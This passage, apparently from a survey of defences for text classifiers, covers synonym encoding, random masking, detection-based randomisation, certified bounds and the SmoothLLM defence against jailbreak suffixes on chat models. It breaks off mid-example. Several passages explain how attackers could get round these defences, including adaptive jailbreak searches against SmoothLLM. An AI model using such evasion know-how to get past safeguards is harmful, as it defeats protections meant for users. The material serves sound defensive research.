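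The tokenisers of models such as BERT split less common words into pieces. One synonym may be a single token and another may be three, so a developer cannot merge synonyms by merging rows of BERT's vocabulary. SEM avoids this by encoding whole words before the tokeniser runs. Each code is a real word, such as "good", whose usage BERT has already learned in pre-training, whereas it would have to learn an arbitrary symbol from scratch. SEM cannot give a shared code to a word missing from the dictionary, such as a misspelling.

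### SEM's results

Wang and colleagues tested SEM on long film reviews (IMDB), news items in four categories and Yahoo! Answers questions in ten categories. For each setting, they attacked 200 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, using PWWS, a genetic algorithm and a greedy search. As a baseline, they used PWWS to alter 10% of the training texts, added the altered versions to the training set and retrained the classifier. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy on the full test set, then accuracy under PWWS.

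| Model and task | No defence | Altered texts added | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, film reviews | 88.7% / 4.4% | 89.1% / 5.3% | 86.8% / 71.1% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 87.3% / 2.2% | 89.6% / 3.6% | 86.8% / 77.3% |
| BERT, film reviews | 92.3% / 40.7% | 92.5% / 52.2% | 89.5% / 89.3% |
| CNN, news | 92.3% / 37.5% | 92.2% / 52.0% | 89.7% / 80.5% |
| LSTM, news | 92.6% / 30.0% | 92.8% / 56.0% | 90.9% / 86.5% |
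| BERT, news | 94.6% / 68.0% | 94.7% / 78.0% | 94.1% / 88.5% |
| CNN, questions | 68.4% / 10.3% | 69.3% / 12.5% | 65.8% / 52.6% |
| LSTM, questions | 71.6% / 21.1% | 71.7% / 22.9% | 69.0% / 54.9% |
| BERT, questions | 77.7% / 34.3% | 76.5% / 47.5% | 76.2% / 66.8% |

With SEM, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 89.3% under all three attacks, almost the same as its clean accuracy. With only 200 texts, chance can move a figure by four to seven points, but most of SEM's gains are many times larger. IBP, the certified method in the comparison, did better than SEM for the convolutional neural network (CNN) on news, with 86.0% accuracy under PWWS. However, it reduced the CNN's clean accuracy on film reviews to 78.6%.

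Adding altered texts to the training set hardly helped the smaller networks on film reviews or questions. This is a weak form of adversarial training, because the developer makes the examples only once and they become outdated as the model trains. In their paper on fast gradients, Wang and colleagues compared SEM with adversarial training that makes new examples throughout, combined with logit pairing. On news, the CNN was less accurate with SEM than with adversarial training, by 7.5 points under PWWS and 2.1 points on unaltered text. On questions, the LSTM's accuracy under PWWS was 68.5% with adversarial training and 63.0% with SEM. SEM matched or slightly beat adversarial training in only a few cases, mostly on encyclopedia entries, where both methods kept accuracy above 94%.

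SEM's advantage over this stronger form of adversarial training is therefore its shorter training time. When Yang and colleagues timed both on film reviews, the adversarial training took 15 minutes per epoch for a CNN and 22 for an LSTM, while training with SEM took one minute for either.

SEM is less useful against an attacker who cannot query the target model and prepares texts on another one instead. In Wang and colleagues' tests on news, undefended BERT still classified 90.5% to 93.5% of such texts correctly, compared with 90.5% to 91.0% with SEM and 94.5% to 95.5% with the one-off adversarial training. BERT already resisted these texts well, so SEM brought no gain to offset its small loss of accuracy.

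### Choosing d, k and the word order

Wang and colleagues varied d from 0 to 1.2 on film reviews. Accuracy under attack rose steeply until d reached 0.5, then fell because wider clusters include words that are not synonyms. When they varied k from 5 to 15, accuracy under attack peaked at 10 for the CNN and the LSTMs and changed little for BERT. Even k = 5 protected the smaller networks better than the one-off adversarial training had. Clean accuracy fell slightly as d or k increased.

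The order of words in the dictionary had little effect on clean accuracy but a large effect on robustness. With the dictionary in random order, SEM did much worse under attack, though still better than the one-off adversarial training. Putting the most frequent words first and leaving the rest in random order removed most of the loss. Sorting the top 5,000 words was enough for the smaller networks, and the top 400 for BERT. When two synonyms get different codes, an attacker can exploit the difference in many texts if the words are common, but in few if they are rare.

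### Attackers who use other synonyms

Wang and colleagues built the synonym sets for both the attacks and the defences from the same counter-fitted vectors. PWWS, which normally takes synonyms from WordNet, had to use these vectors too. Replacing a word with another from its cluster left the encoded text unchanged, so an attack could succeed only by finding neighbours with different codes. According to Yang and colleagues, the attacker could choose from four synonyms per word, while the encoder grouped up to ten neighbours. Most of the attacker's options were therefore probably in the original word's cluster.

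Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight synonyms per word and 1,000 texts. Under PWWS, BERT's accuracy on film reviews with SEM was 72.3%, compared with 89.3% in the original test. Without SEM it was 16.6%, compared with 40.7% originally. SEM therefore still made a large difference, but it no longer prevented nearly all of the loss in accuracy. On Yelp reviews with ratings from one to five stars, PWWS cut the encoded classifier's accuracy from 63.7% to 39.9%.

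An attacker can also leave a cluster in small steps. *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019), an early version of the SEM paper, tested a genetic algorithm that can replace the same word more than once, for example going from "good" to "great" and then to a synonym of "great" with a different code. Without a defence, this attack cut accuracy on film reviews to 0.9% for both the CNN and the LSTM. With SEM, accuracy was 65.1% for the CNN and 71.2% for the LSTM, about six points lower than under PWWS. The later version of the paper omits this attack.

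SEM's authors took part in all of these tests, and the attackers' synonyms always came from the same kind of vectors as the encoder's. No other group appears to have attacked SEM with synonyms from WordNet or from a language model's predictions. No one seems to have built an adaptive attack that searches the table for synonyms with different codes, which would be easy for an attacker with a copy. The 89.3% is good evidence that SEM blocks the swaps its table covers, but little evidence that it blocks other swaps.

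### What merging words loses

SEM lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments. To test how much a classifier depends on exact wording, they also replaced 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary dictionary words. An undefended CNN lost only 2.4 points of accuracy, and they concluded that merging near-synonyms does little harm.

The test only loosely resembles SEM. Random replacement mostly changes words that don't affect the label, and a news item usually contains several other clues to its topic. SEM changes the same words in every text, including those that express a judgement. There is little support so far for the reasonable expectation that this lowers accuracy most where degree matters, as in a star rating. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SEM lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.9 points on five-star Yelp reviews and by 2.1 to 2.5 points on film reviews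 labelled positive or negative.

The quality of the vectors may matter more. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists 30 neighbours of "team" in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. They include "squad" and "group", but also "machine", "tasks" and "pc". SEM's limits on distance and number would exclude some of these. If any of the unrelated words remained, a classifier that sorts sports news from technology news would lose one of its most useful words for telling them apart.

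A word with several meanings causes the opposite problem, because SEM can give it only one code. Yang and colleagues use the example of "substantial", which belongs to two groups of synonyms with related but different meanings. SEM assigns it to only one of these groups. An attacker who replaces "substantial" with a word from the other group therefore changes the encoded text, even when that word is the better synonym in context.

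### Robust Encodings for typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applies shared codes to misspellings and defines two requirements for a good encoding. Stability means that all the altered versions of a sentence receive only a few different encodings. Fidelity means that different sentences keep different encodings, so that a model can still do its task. Sharing each code among more words generally increases stability but reduces fidelity. SEM's d and k control the same trade-off, but SEM has no formula that weighs one side against the other.

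The attacker in this work may make one edit to each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two adjacent letters, but the first and last letters must stay fixed. Even the short sentence "the movie was miserable" has about 432 million possible versions under these rules. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so if the two words have different codes, the code for "aut" cannot match both.

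Jones and colleagues built codes for the 100,000 most frequent words in two ways. The first puts two words in the same cluster whenever a chain of shared typos connects them. This gives the greatest stability, but it also merges "at" with "about", which have no typo in common. The second starts with a separate cluster for each word and keeps merging the pair of clusters that most improves

γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, with γ = 0.3.

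Stab is −Σ ρ(w) · n(w), where ρ(w) is the word's share of all the words people write and n(w) is the number of different codes its typos can receive. The best possible value is −1, when each word's typos all share one code. Fid is a penalty for merging. It treats each word as a separate direction in space and measures how far the word lies from its cluster's average, with frequent words counting more. For a cluster of two words with frequencies ρ₁ and ρ₂, the penalty works out as

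2ρ₁ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂).

The penalty for merging two words that each make up 1% of all text is 0.01. Merging one of them with a word that makes up 0.01% has a penalty of about 0.0002, a fiftieth as much. The method therefore tends to merge rare words with common ones and keep common words separate. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from.

After encoding, most sentences have fewer than nine possible versions, and 66% of short film reviews have only one. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every version and compute its exact accuracy against the strongest possible attacker. They counted the very few sentences with more than 10,000 versions as failures. The table gives averages for BERT over six language-understanding tasks. The attack in the third column tries only a small share of the possible typos.

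| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Exact worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Random typos added to training | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Encoding, linked clusters | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Encoding, balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced encoding beat the typo corrector by 36 points, even though its score accounts for every allowed typo and the corrector's reflects only a weak search for harmful ones. It also lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points, far more than SEM does. One likely reason is that merging words with similar spellings but unrelated meanings, such as "at" and "aunt", destroys more information than merging synonyms. The loss was greatest on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%.

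All six tasks used the same encoding, though the developer still had to fine-tune BERT on encoded text for each. The encoder runs before the tokeniser, so it doesn't matter if a typo changes the number of pieces BERT splits a word into. Jones and colleagues write that the framework extends easily to synonyms, but they did not test this. Linking every chain of near-synonyms could create very large clusters, as the path from "good" to "superb" suggests, so synonym encoding would also have to balance stability and fidelity.

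### Averaging the embeddings of synonyms

Alshemali and Kalita (2020), in *Generalization to Mitigate Synonym Substitution Attacks*, blur the difference between synonyms in each incoming text without building a table or retraining the model.

1. It misspells each word in turn and notes how far the classifier's score changes, to find the five most important words.
2. It looks up the synonyms of those five words in WordNet.
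3. It makes five copies of the text. In each copy it replaces one important word's embedding with the average of its synonyms' embeddings.
4. It classifies the five copies and takes the majority answer.

The averages are rough because the important words had only 2.15 synonyms each. Each copy also changes only one word. If the attacker replaced two words, at most two of the five copies undo part of the attack, so the majority vote is correct only if averaging other words also moves the score towards the correct label.

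The defence still achieves high accuracy. On 1,280 film reviews, the PWWS attack cut a CNN's accuracy from 76.5% to 24.6%, and the defence raised it to 68.0%. For a bidirectional LSTM, the defence raised accuracy under PWWS from 5.1% to 67.2%. Clean accuracy also rose, by 3.5 points for the CNN and 5.5 points for the LSTM.

These gains are hard to interpret because the undefended models were unusually poor. Wang and colleagues' CNN had a clean accuracy of 88.7% on the same collection. On news items, Alshemali and Kalita's BERT scored 65.6%, while Wang and colleagues' scored 94.6%. The gains may arise simply because a vote over five slightly different inputs helps a weak classifier. On the two neural networks, the gains were also about nine points larger on average against PWWS than against a genetic attack. Alshemali and Kalita suggest that this is because PWWS and their defence both use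 WordNet.

The method needs less training but is slow in use. Film reviews in the data average 262 words, so ranking the words in a review takes about 263 runs of the classifier and the vote takes five more, whereas SEM needs one run.

### From shared codes to nearby embeddings

Yang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on SEM, later replaced the shared codes with a softer rule. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), keeps every word but trains the embeddings so that synonyms lie close together and other words stay apart. For each word it adds to the classifier's ordinary loss the term

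(average distance to synonyms) − (average distance to random words, each capped at α) + α.

Suppose α is 6, a word's two synonyms are 0.5 and 1.5 away, and two random words are 4 and 9 away. The synonyms' average distance is 1. The random words' average is (4 + 6)/2 = 5, because their distances are capped at α. The term is therefore 1 − 5 + 6 = 2. Training can lower it by moving the synonyms closer or the nearer random word farther away, but moving the other random word farther away has no effect.

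This lets "substantial" stay near both of its groups. After training, its average distance was 0.0004 from the first group, 3.85 from the second and 6.69 from an unrelated one. When Yang and colleagues set α to zero, so that nothing kept other words apart, clean accuracy was the lowest of all the settings they tried. They attribute this to words with several meanings, which pull all their synonyms into one cluster.

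FTML did better than SEM on BERT in the eight-synonym test. On film reviews, FTML had 91.3% clean accuracy and 81.2% under the PWWS attack, compared with 89.9% and 72.3% for SEM. On five-star reviews, FTML had 55.4% accuracy under PWWS and SEM had 39.9%, while their clean accuracies were within a point of each other. FTML increased the time to fine-tune BERT on film reviews from 11 to 12 minutes per epoch. Its embeddings also worked in other networks. An LSTM with ordinary training and frozen embeddings from an FTML-trained CNN kept 80.2% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 1.9% with standard frozen vectors.

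Unlike SEM, FTML needs one embedding for each word, but BERT splits some words into pieces. Yang and colleagues therefore added whole words to BERT's vocabulary until it covered the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset, and started each new embedding at the average of the embeddings of the word's pieces. The vocabulary grew from 30,522 entries to 59,734. Covering only 30,000 words reduced accuracy under PWWS from 81.2% to 64.7%. The larger vocabulary did not noticeably affect the clean accuracy of an ordinary BERT.

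Like SEM, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) rewrites the input, but it doesn't require retraining the model. It replaces suspicious rare words with more common synonyms. In *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, Huang, Yang and colleagues found that FGWS lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film reviews from 82.6% to 62.3%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 89.6%.

Ge, Hu and Zhao found in *Towards Trustworthy NLP* that attacked texts score as less natural than the originals under GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Their method, UMPS, picks the 10% of words that most affect the classifier's answer and replaces each with the WordNet synonym that GPT-2 scores as most natural in the surrounding sentence. On film reviews altered by PWWS, UMPS raised BERT's accuracy from 54.3% to 79.6%, compared with 70.0% for FGWS, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.6%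 to 91.9%. Ge and colleagues measured how many attacks UMPS could repair after they had succeeded against the undefended model. This does not test UMPS against an attacker who searches with the defence in place.

SEM always replaces a given word in the same way, so an attacker can learn its table. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) criticises both these fixed substitutions and the separate encoding stage before training, and proposes choosing synonyms at random instead.

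## Random changes to the input

Input randomisation makes random changes to copies of each incoming text, classifies all the copies, and combines the results by voting or averaging the scores. The changes differ each time, so an attacker cannot learn them in advance.

The attacker in the first example changed a positive review to "The plot is thin but the performing is truly terrific", which the classifier labelled negative. Suppose five masked copies of the changed review get positive scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.40. The masks hide at least one of the attacker's two words in the first three copies and neither word in the last two. The vote is three to two for positive, and the average score is 0.65.

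Random changes to the input work as a defence because an attack usually depends on a particular combination of words. The attacker stops as soon as the label flips, so the text is often only just misclassified, and removing one altered word can be enough to restore the correct label.

### Replacing, masking or dropping words

*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* describes Random Substitution Encoding (RSE), which replaces words with random synonyms both in training and in use. Each time training reaches a text, RSE draws a substitution rate from a set range, picks that share of the words at random, and swaps each for a random synonym, keeping the text's label. The classifier therefore sees a different version of the text in every epoch, while the training set stays the same size. RSE alters new texts in the same way, but makes only one altered copy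 of each, so there are no predictions from several copies to combine.

On long film reviews, the PWWS attack cut a CNN's accuracy to 13.5% without a defence and 81.2% with RSE. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 87.6% and 87.8%. For an LSTM that sorts questions by topic, RSE raised accuracy under PWWS from 29.1% to 64.3%. The paper reports better results for RSE than for SEM in most settings, but the SEM figures come from an earlier publication rather than a new run.

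With a single random copy, the same text can get a different score each time the attacker sends it. Some of RSE's apparent robustness may therefore come from noise in the scores that makes the attacker's search less effective. An attacker could send each candidate several times and average the scores, which the attacks in the paper did not do.

RSE and *SAFER* (2020) both need a list of synonyms. SAFER classifies many copies of the input, each with random synonyms, to calculate a robustness guarantee. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which needs no list because it hides a fixed share of the words in each copy instead. It replaces them with the mask token used to pre-train BERT and RoBERTa, so the model can partly infer the missing words. Masking can hide misspelled words as well as synonyms, so the defence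 also covers character-level attacks.

A third option is to drop words altogether. Sample Shielding, from *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022), makes 100 samples of a text, each containing a random 30% of its words or sentences, and takes a vote among the classifier's labels for them. The classifier needs no retraining and no special marker, so a developer can shield a classifier that belongs to another company.

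### How many words to hide

Suppose a defender masks each word of a news item with probability 0.9, and the attacker has altered five words. The probability that a masked copy contains none of the altered words is 0.9^5, or 59%. If the classifier labels those copies correctly, the majority vote is correct regardless of how it labels the rest. With seven altered words, the share falls to 0.9^7, or 48%, which is no longer a majority.

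RanMASK masks a fixed number of words instead of deciding on each word separately, which changes these figures only slightly. If it keeps exactly four words of a 44-word item, the shares are 61% and 49%.

An attack that alters seven words may still fail when the classifier is given randomly changed copies of the input. About 48% of the copies contain none of the seven altered words, 37% contain exactly one, and only 15% contain two or more. Zeng and colleagues note that only some of the altered words are often not enough to fool the classifier.

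Masking 90% of the words leaves the classifier to judge a 44-word news item from about four words. This can work for classifying topics because a report on a football match has many words that point to sport, and any one of them may be enough. It works less well for very short items, since an item of 11 to 20 words keeps only one or two. Zeng and colleagues found that clean accuracy on such items was 80.0% with RanMASK and 93.1% without it. For items of more than 50 words, the figures were 90.2% and 95.1%.

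The sentiment of a short review may depend on one word. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, masking 90% of the words hides it in nine copies out of ten. On single sentences from film reviews, RanMASK's clean accuracy was 92.4% with 30% of the words masked, 84.3% with 60%, and 49.6% with 90%, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

Inference between sentences is harder still, because the answer can depend on a pair of words. "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is awake", but a classifier needs both "asleep" and "awake" to detect this. At a masking rate of 90%, both words survive in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of copies, compared with 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% at a rate of 15%. However, at 15%, a word the attacker has altered also survives in 85% of copies.

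Zeng and colleagues set the rate separately for each dataset and chose 30% for both long film reviews and film-review sentences. The table shows their results for RoBERTa without a defence and with the score-averaging version of RanMASK. Voting usually gave higher accuracy under attack, partly because it hides small changes in the scores from the attacker.

| Task | Words masked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
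|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 90% | 93.9% → 89.1% | 15.8% → 42.7% |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 91.5% → 93.0% | 0.5% → 23.5% |
| Film-review sentences | 30% | 94.3% → 92.9% | 5.4% → 8.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 15% | 91.0% → 89.4% | 3.9% → 10.8% |

RanMASK helped most on news, where it could hide the most words, and helped very little on single sentences. Clean accuracy rose on long film reviews. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier relies too much on words that have little to do with the label, and that masking reduces this reliance.

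The calculation also implies that masking should weaken as the attacker alters more words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK's accuracy on news fell to 19.8% under MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases as well as single words.

*RobustMask* (2025) extends masking to models that rank texts, such as search results, to protect the ranking against altered documents.

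### How many copies, and whether to train on them

More copies make the combined answer less dependent on luck. If 59% of masked copies get the right label and the rest get the wrong one, a vote of 11 copies is right 73% of the time, and a vote of 101 copies about 97% of the time. But if only 48% of copies get the right label, adding copies makes a wrong result more likely. A developer therefore has to find a suitable masking rate before using computation on more copies.

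In Rusert and Srinivasan's tests with an LSTM, accuracy under attack improved clearly with more than 30 samples and levelled off at around 90 for long film reviews and 50 for news items. Keeping 20% to 40% of the words in each sample worked best, and accuracy dropped sharply at 60% or more.

Training on altered text prepares a classifier for the altered text it will receive in use. RanMASK's classifier is trained on texts masked at the same rate as the copies it will classify. When *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* lowered the masking rate on news from 90% to 30%, it also retrained the classifier so that the rates still matched. The lower rate gave higher clean accuracy, but a developer who wants a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness may have to retrain the classifier.

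Sample Shielding avoids this work but can lower accuracy. Sampling words lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 91.3% to 86.8% on long film reviews and from 99.6% to 94.5% on news. Sampling whole sentences left accuracy on the reviews almost unchanged, at 91.5%, probably because the sampled text still consisted of complete sentences, like the text BERT was trained on. Sentence sampling gave little protection on news items, which have few sentences to choose from. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on news to 18.7% without a defence, 29.6% with sentence sampling and 75.5% with word sampling.

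In those tests the attacker prepared the altered texts on an unshielded copy of the classifier. Rusert and Srinivasan also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and ran the attack on a shielded copy, with 30 samples per text. On 100 news items, BERT's accuracy was 48% on the attacker's copy. When the attacker submitted the altered texts to the real classifier, which drew new samples, accuracy was 81%.

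The difference arises because the attack stops the first time a text gets the wrong label, which sometimes happens only because of an unlucky draw of samples. The next draw often gives the right label again. The 81% therefore applies only if the attacker submits each text once and does not check it first. An attacker could keep searching until a text fooled the shielded copy on several draws in a row, but Rusert and Srinivasan did not test this.

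### Aiming the changes at suspicious words

Masking words at random mostly hides words the attacker never changed. If the defender can guess which words are suspicious, masking the same number of words is more effective.

Zeng and colleagues tried this on film-review sentences. When 30% of the words are masked, two altered words both stay unmasked in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of copies, which is too many for a reliable vote. They therefore used a language model to estimate how probable each word was in its context, and masked improbable words more often. With voting, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 12.9% to 23.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.6%.

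*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) presents RSMI, a method that combines two kinds of change and uses gradients to choose which words to change.

1. It adds random noise to the outputs of the network's hidden layers, in training and in use.
2. It calculates how strongly the loss depends on each word's embedding, as A2T does, and masks the words with the largest gradients. New texts have no known label, so it uses the classifier's own prediction in place of the label.
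3. It runs the masked text through the noisy network a few times and takes a vote.
4. If the vote is not clear enough, it makes a larger set of copies, each with a different random selection of the top-ranked words masked, and votes again.

Most ordinary texts do not need the second vote, which saves computation. On long film reviews, RSMI raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.9% to 56.4%, and its clean accuracy from 90.6% to 92.2%. The noise alone raised accuracy under TextFooler to 34.9%, and the masks added another 21.5 points. Under PWWS, the noise alone gave 57.0%, and the masks added only 1.7 points.

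### Randomising only suspicious texts

Most texts that reach a classifier come from honest users, and altering them can only lose information. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) therefore add a detector in ADFAR (Anomaly Detection with Frequency-Aware Randomization), the method they present in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*.

ADFAR's detector is a second output on the same network as the classifier, and it estimates whether someone has altered the text. If the text looks normal, ADFAR keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise, it replaces 30% of the words, classifies the new version and uses that label instead.

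ADFAR replaces 30% of the words in an input, starting with the rare ones and choosing the rest at random. For each word it replaces, it finds the 20 nearest synonyms, keeps the 10 most common, and picks one of those at random. Attackers tend to swap common words for rarer ones, and models such as BERT handle common words more reliably, so substituting more common words undoes some of the damage.

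Bao and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training set and added the altered texts to it. They then added randomised versions of all the texts, so that the classifier would get used to them. The table shows what each part contributed when BERT classified short film reviews.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% |
| Training on attacked texts | 85.6% | 34.6% |
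| The same, and randomising every text | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| The same, but randomising only suspicious texts | 86.6% | 66.0% |

Randomisation accounts for most of the robustness. The detector lowers robustness by 6.8 points and raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points, which is worthwhile for a service that few people attack but not for a spam filter.

The detector caught 84% of altered reviews. Its precision of 90.1% implies about 46 false alarms among the 500 unaltered reviews in the test. A false alarm does little harm, since ADFAR only rewrites the text and classifies it again. However, ADFAR does not randomise altered texts that the detector misses.

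ADFAR also did well on inference between sentences, where masking had struggled. On MNLI it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.3% to 67.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.6%. A synonym keeps most of the information that a mask deletes, which may partly explain the contrast with RanMASK. But Bao and colleagues also trained on examples generated by TextFooler and took synonyms from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, so the two results are not a fair comparison of masks and synonyms.

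On short film reviews, other attacks lowered ADFAR's accuracy no further than TextFooler did. Accuracy was 74.2% under PWWS and 70.4% under a genetic algorithm. On film-review sentences, the genetic algorithm cut accuracy to 72.2%, slightly below the 73.8% under TextFooler. All these attacks choose words only to change the label. An attacker who also chose words to get past the detector could avoid the randomisation, but Bao and colleagues did not test this.

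### Corrupting the text and then repairing it

A defender can also try to restore the information that random changes destroy. *RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first corrupts a text and then repairs it with a second BERT.

1. RMLM selects 25% of the tokens at random. It replaces half of these with random synonyms from WordNet and most of the rest with masks, markers for unknown words or random tokens. It leaves a tenth of them unchanged.
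2. The second BERT, which has learned to undo such corruption on the training texts, predicts the original token at each position. RMLM draws from these predictions at random instead of always taking the likeliest token.
3. It draws two repaired versions and classifies both. If the labels differ, RMLM treats the text as adversarial. Otherwise it uses the version on which the classifier is more certain.

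The corruption breaks up the attacker's combination of words, and the repair replaces some of the remaining unusual words with more typical ones. RMLM trains the two networks together so that the classifier learns to classify repaired text. It skips comparing labels when the classifier has very low confidence in its label for either version, because ordinary short texts would otherwise cause too many false alarms.

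On news items, RMLM raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 39.0% to 81.0%, compared with 59.7% for RanMASK in the same tests. Clean accuracy hardly changed, falling from 94.4% to 94.1%. On film-review sentences, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 52.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.9%. A short sentence gives the second BERT little context for repairing a word.

On news under BERT-Attack, the defence improved accuracy only when it included the comparison of labels. Accuracy was 48.1% with the comparison and 27.2% without it, against 38.8% for BERT with no defence.

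RMLM's repair step also gives attackers something new to exploit. Wang and colleagues built an adaptive attack that extends PWWS by inserting mask markers and other special tokens into the text. The second BERT tends to replace these with ordinary words, which can change the meaning of the passage before the classifier reads it. On news, in a version of RMLM that never skips the comparison, accuracy was 46.4% under this attack, compared with 76.3% under ordinary PWWS. The attack changed 63% of the words on average, compared with 42.5% for ordinary PWWS, so many of the successful texts had probably lost much of their original meaning. A service could also delete special tokens from users' input.

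Refilling masked words does not necessarily let a defender mask more of them. *MaskPure* (2024) masks words in many copies of the input, refills the gaps, and then classifies the copies. With 70% of the words masked, its clean accuracy on news was 93.1%, compared with 94.5% for RanMASK, which leaves the masks in place. A language model that fills the gaps with plausible words cannot recover a fact that no longer appears anywhere in the text.

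### Random characters in prompts to chat models

A defender has to vote on whether a chat model's reply is harmful, because the reply has no fixed label. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) do this for jailbreaks.

1. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and changes a set percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered characters, or replace one unbroken run of them.
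2. It sends every copy to the chat model.
3. A checking program decides which replies comply with a harmful request, and SmoothLLM takes a vote.
4. It returns one of the replies on the winning side, chosen at random.

The defence needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights. It relies on the fragility of suffixes found by gradient search. These are strings of odd characters, and changing 10% of the characters in a suffix usually stops it from working.

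The prompts in the Llama 2 tests averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Suppose this stops the attack in 80% of copies. With a majority vote over ten copies, the attack succeeds only if at least six still produce a harmful reply, which happens less than 1% of the time.

Without the defence, suffix search succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, and on 51% of requests to Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% when the defence made more than six copies of each prompt and replaced characters at scattered positions in each copy.

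SmoothLLM helps less against jailbreaks in ordinary language, because a model can still understand a persuasive request with a few typos. SmoothLLM roughly halved the success rate of iterative rewriting attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4, and reduced it far more on GPT-3.5.

Each copy requires a separate call to the model, but two copies give much of the benefit. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, suffix search succeeded on 13.9% of requests to Vicuna and 3.1% to Llama 2. Robey and colleagues point out that an attacker needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while the defence typically uses 20 calls or fewer. But the defender has to make those calls for every prompt, including all the harmless ones.

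The typos also make the answers worse. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. With more changes, the models sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some automatic checkers counted that reply as a successful jailbreak, which made heavy changes look less safe than they were.

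*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that this lowers answer quality too much for the robustness it adds, and proposes random changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. Such changes are easier for the model to interpret, but they may also preserve a jailbreak that works through its meaning.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. An attacker can't compute gradients through random character changes, so they searched for suffixes against a stand-in that randomises tokens instead. Those suffixes worked no better on SmoothLLM than ordinary ones, but this result depends on how well the stand-in approximates SmoothLLM. In adaptive evaluations from 2025 and 2026, jailbreak defences have generally done much worse than in their developers' own tests. Against a randomised defence, an attacker can test many randomly altered copies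 of each candidate prompt during the search, or start from natural wording that still works with a few typos.

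## Guarantees against every allowed substitution

A classifier that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* by trying every permitted edit. They adversarially trained a small classifier of film-review sentences and allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with an adjacent one on the keyboard. Accuracy was 74.9% under the attack used in training, but 25.8% when they tested every combination of typos, up to 1.4 million per sentence. With synonyms, which gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, the figures were much closer, at 76.8% and 74.6%.

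Testing a classifier on every permitted version of a text is seldom possible. Long film reviews have a median of 10^31 permitted versions under the substitution rules in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). A certificate is a proof that none of these versions changes the classifier's answer, and it removes the need to test each one.

### What a certificate covers

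A certificate applies to one text, one classifier and one set of permitted edits. In most of this work, the attacker may replace every word at once, each with any member of its synonym set. Jia and colleagues build each set from up to eight of the word's neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. They fix the sets from the original text, so an attacker cannot replace a word with a synonym and then replace that synonym with one of its own.

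Within those limits, the certificate holds against any attacker, including one who has the model's weights and knows the defence. It does not cover an attacker who substitutes a word that isn't on the list, inserts or deletes a word, or paraphrases the sentence.

A certificate also depends on the quality of the synonym list. If the set for "compelling" contains "unconvincing", a certified classifier must give a text the same label with either word.

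### Interval bound propagation on one small layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the lowest and highest values that each number in the network could take under any allowed substitution. If the correct label's score stays above the others even in the worst case, the text is certified.

Suppose a one-word review reads "wonderful", and the attacker may replace it with "superb" or "terrific". In the earlier two-number example, the three words are at (1.0, 1.0), (1.1, 0.7) and (1.4, 1.1).

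1. IBP draws the smallest upright box around the three points. The first number, x₁, lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and the second, x₂, between 0.7 and 1.1.
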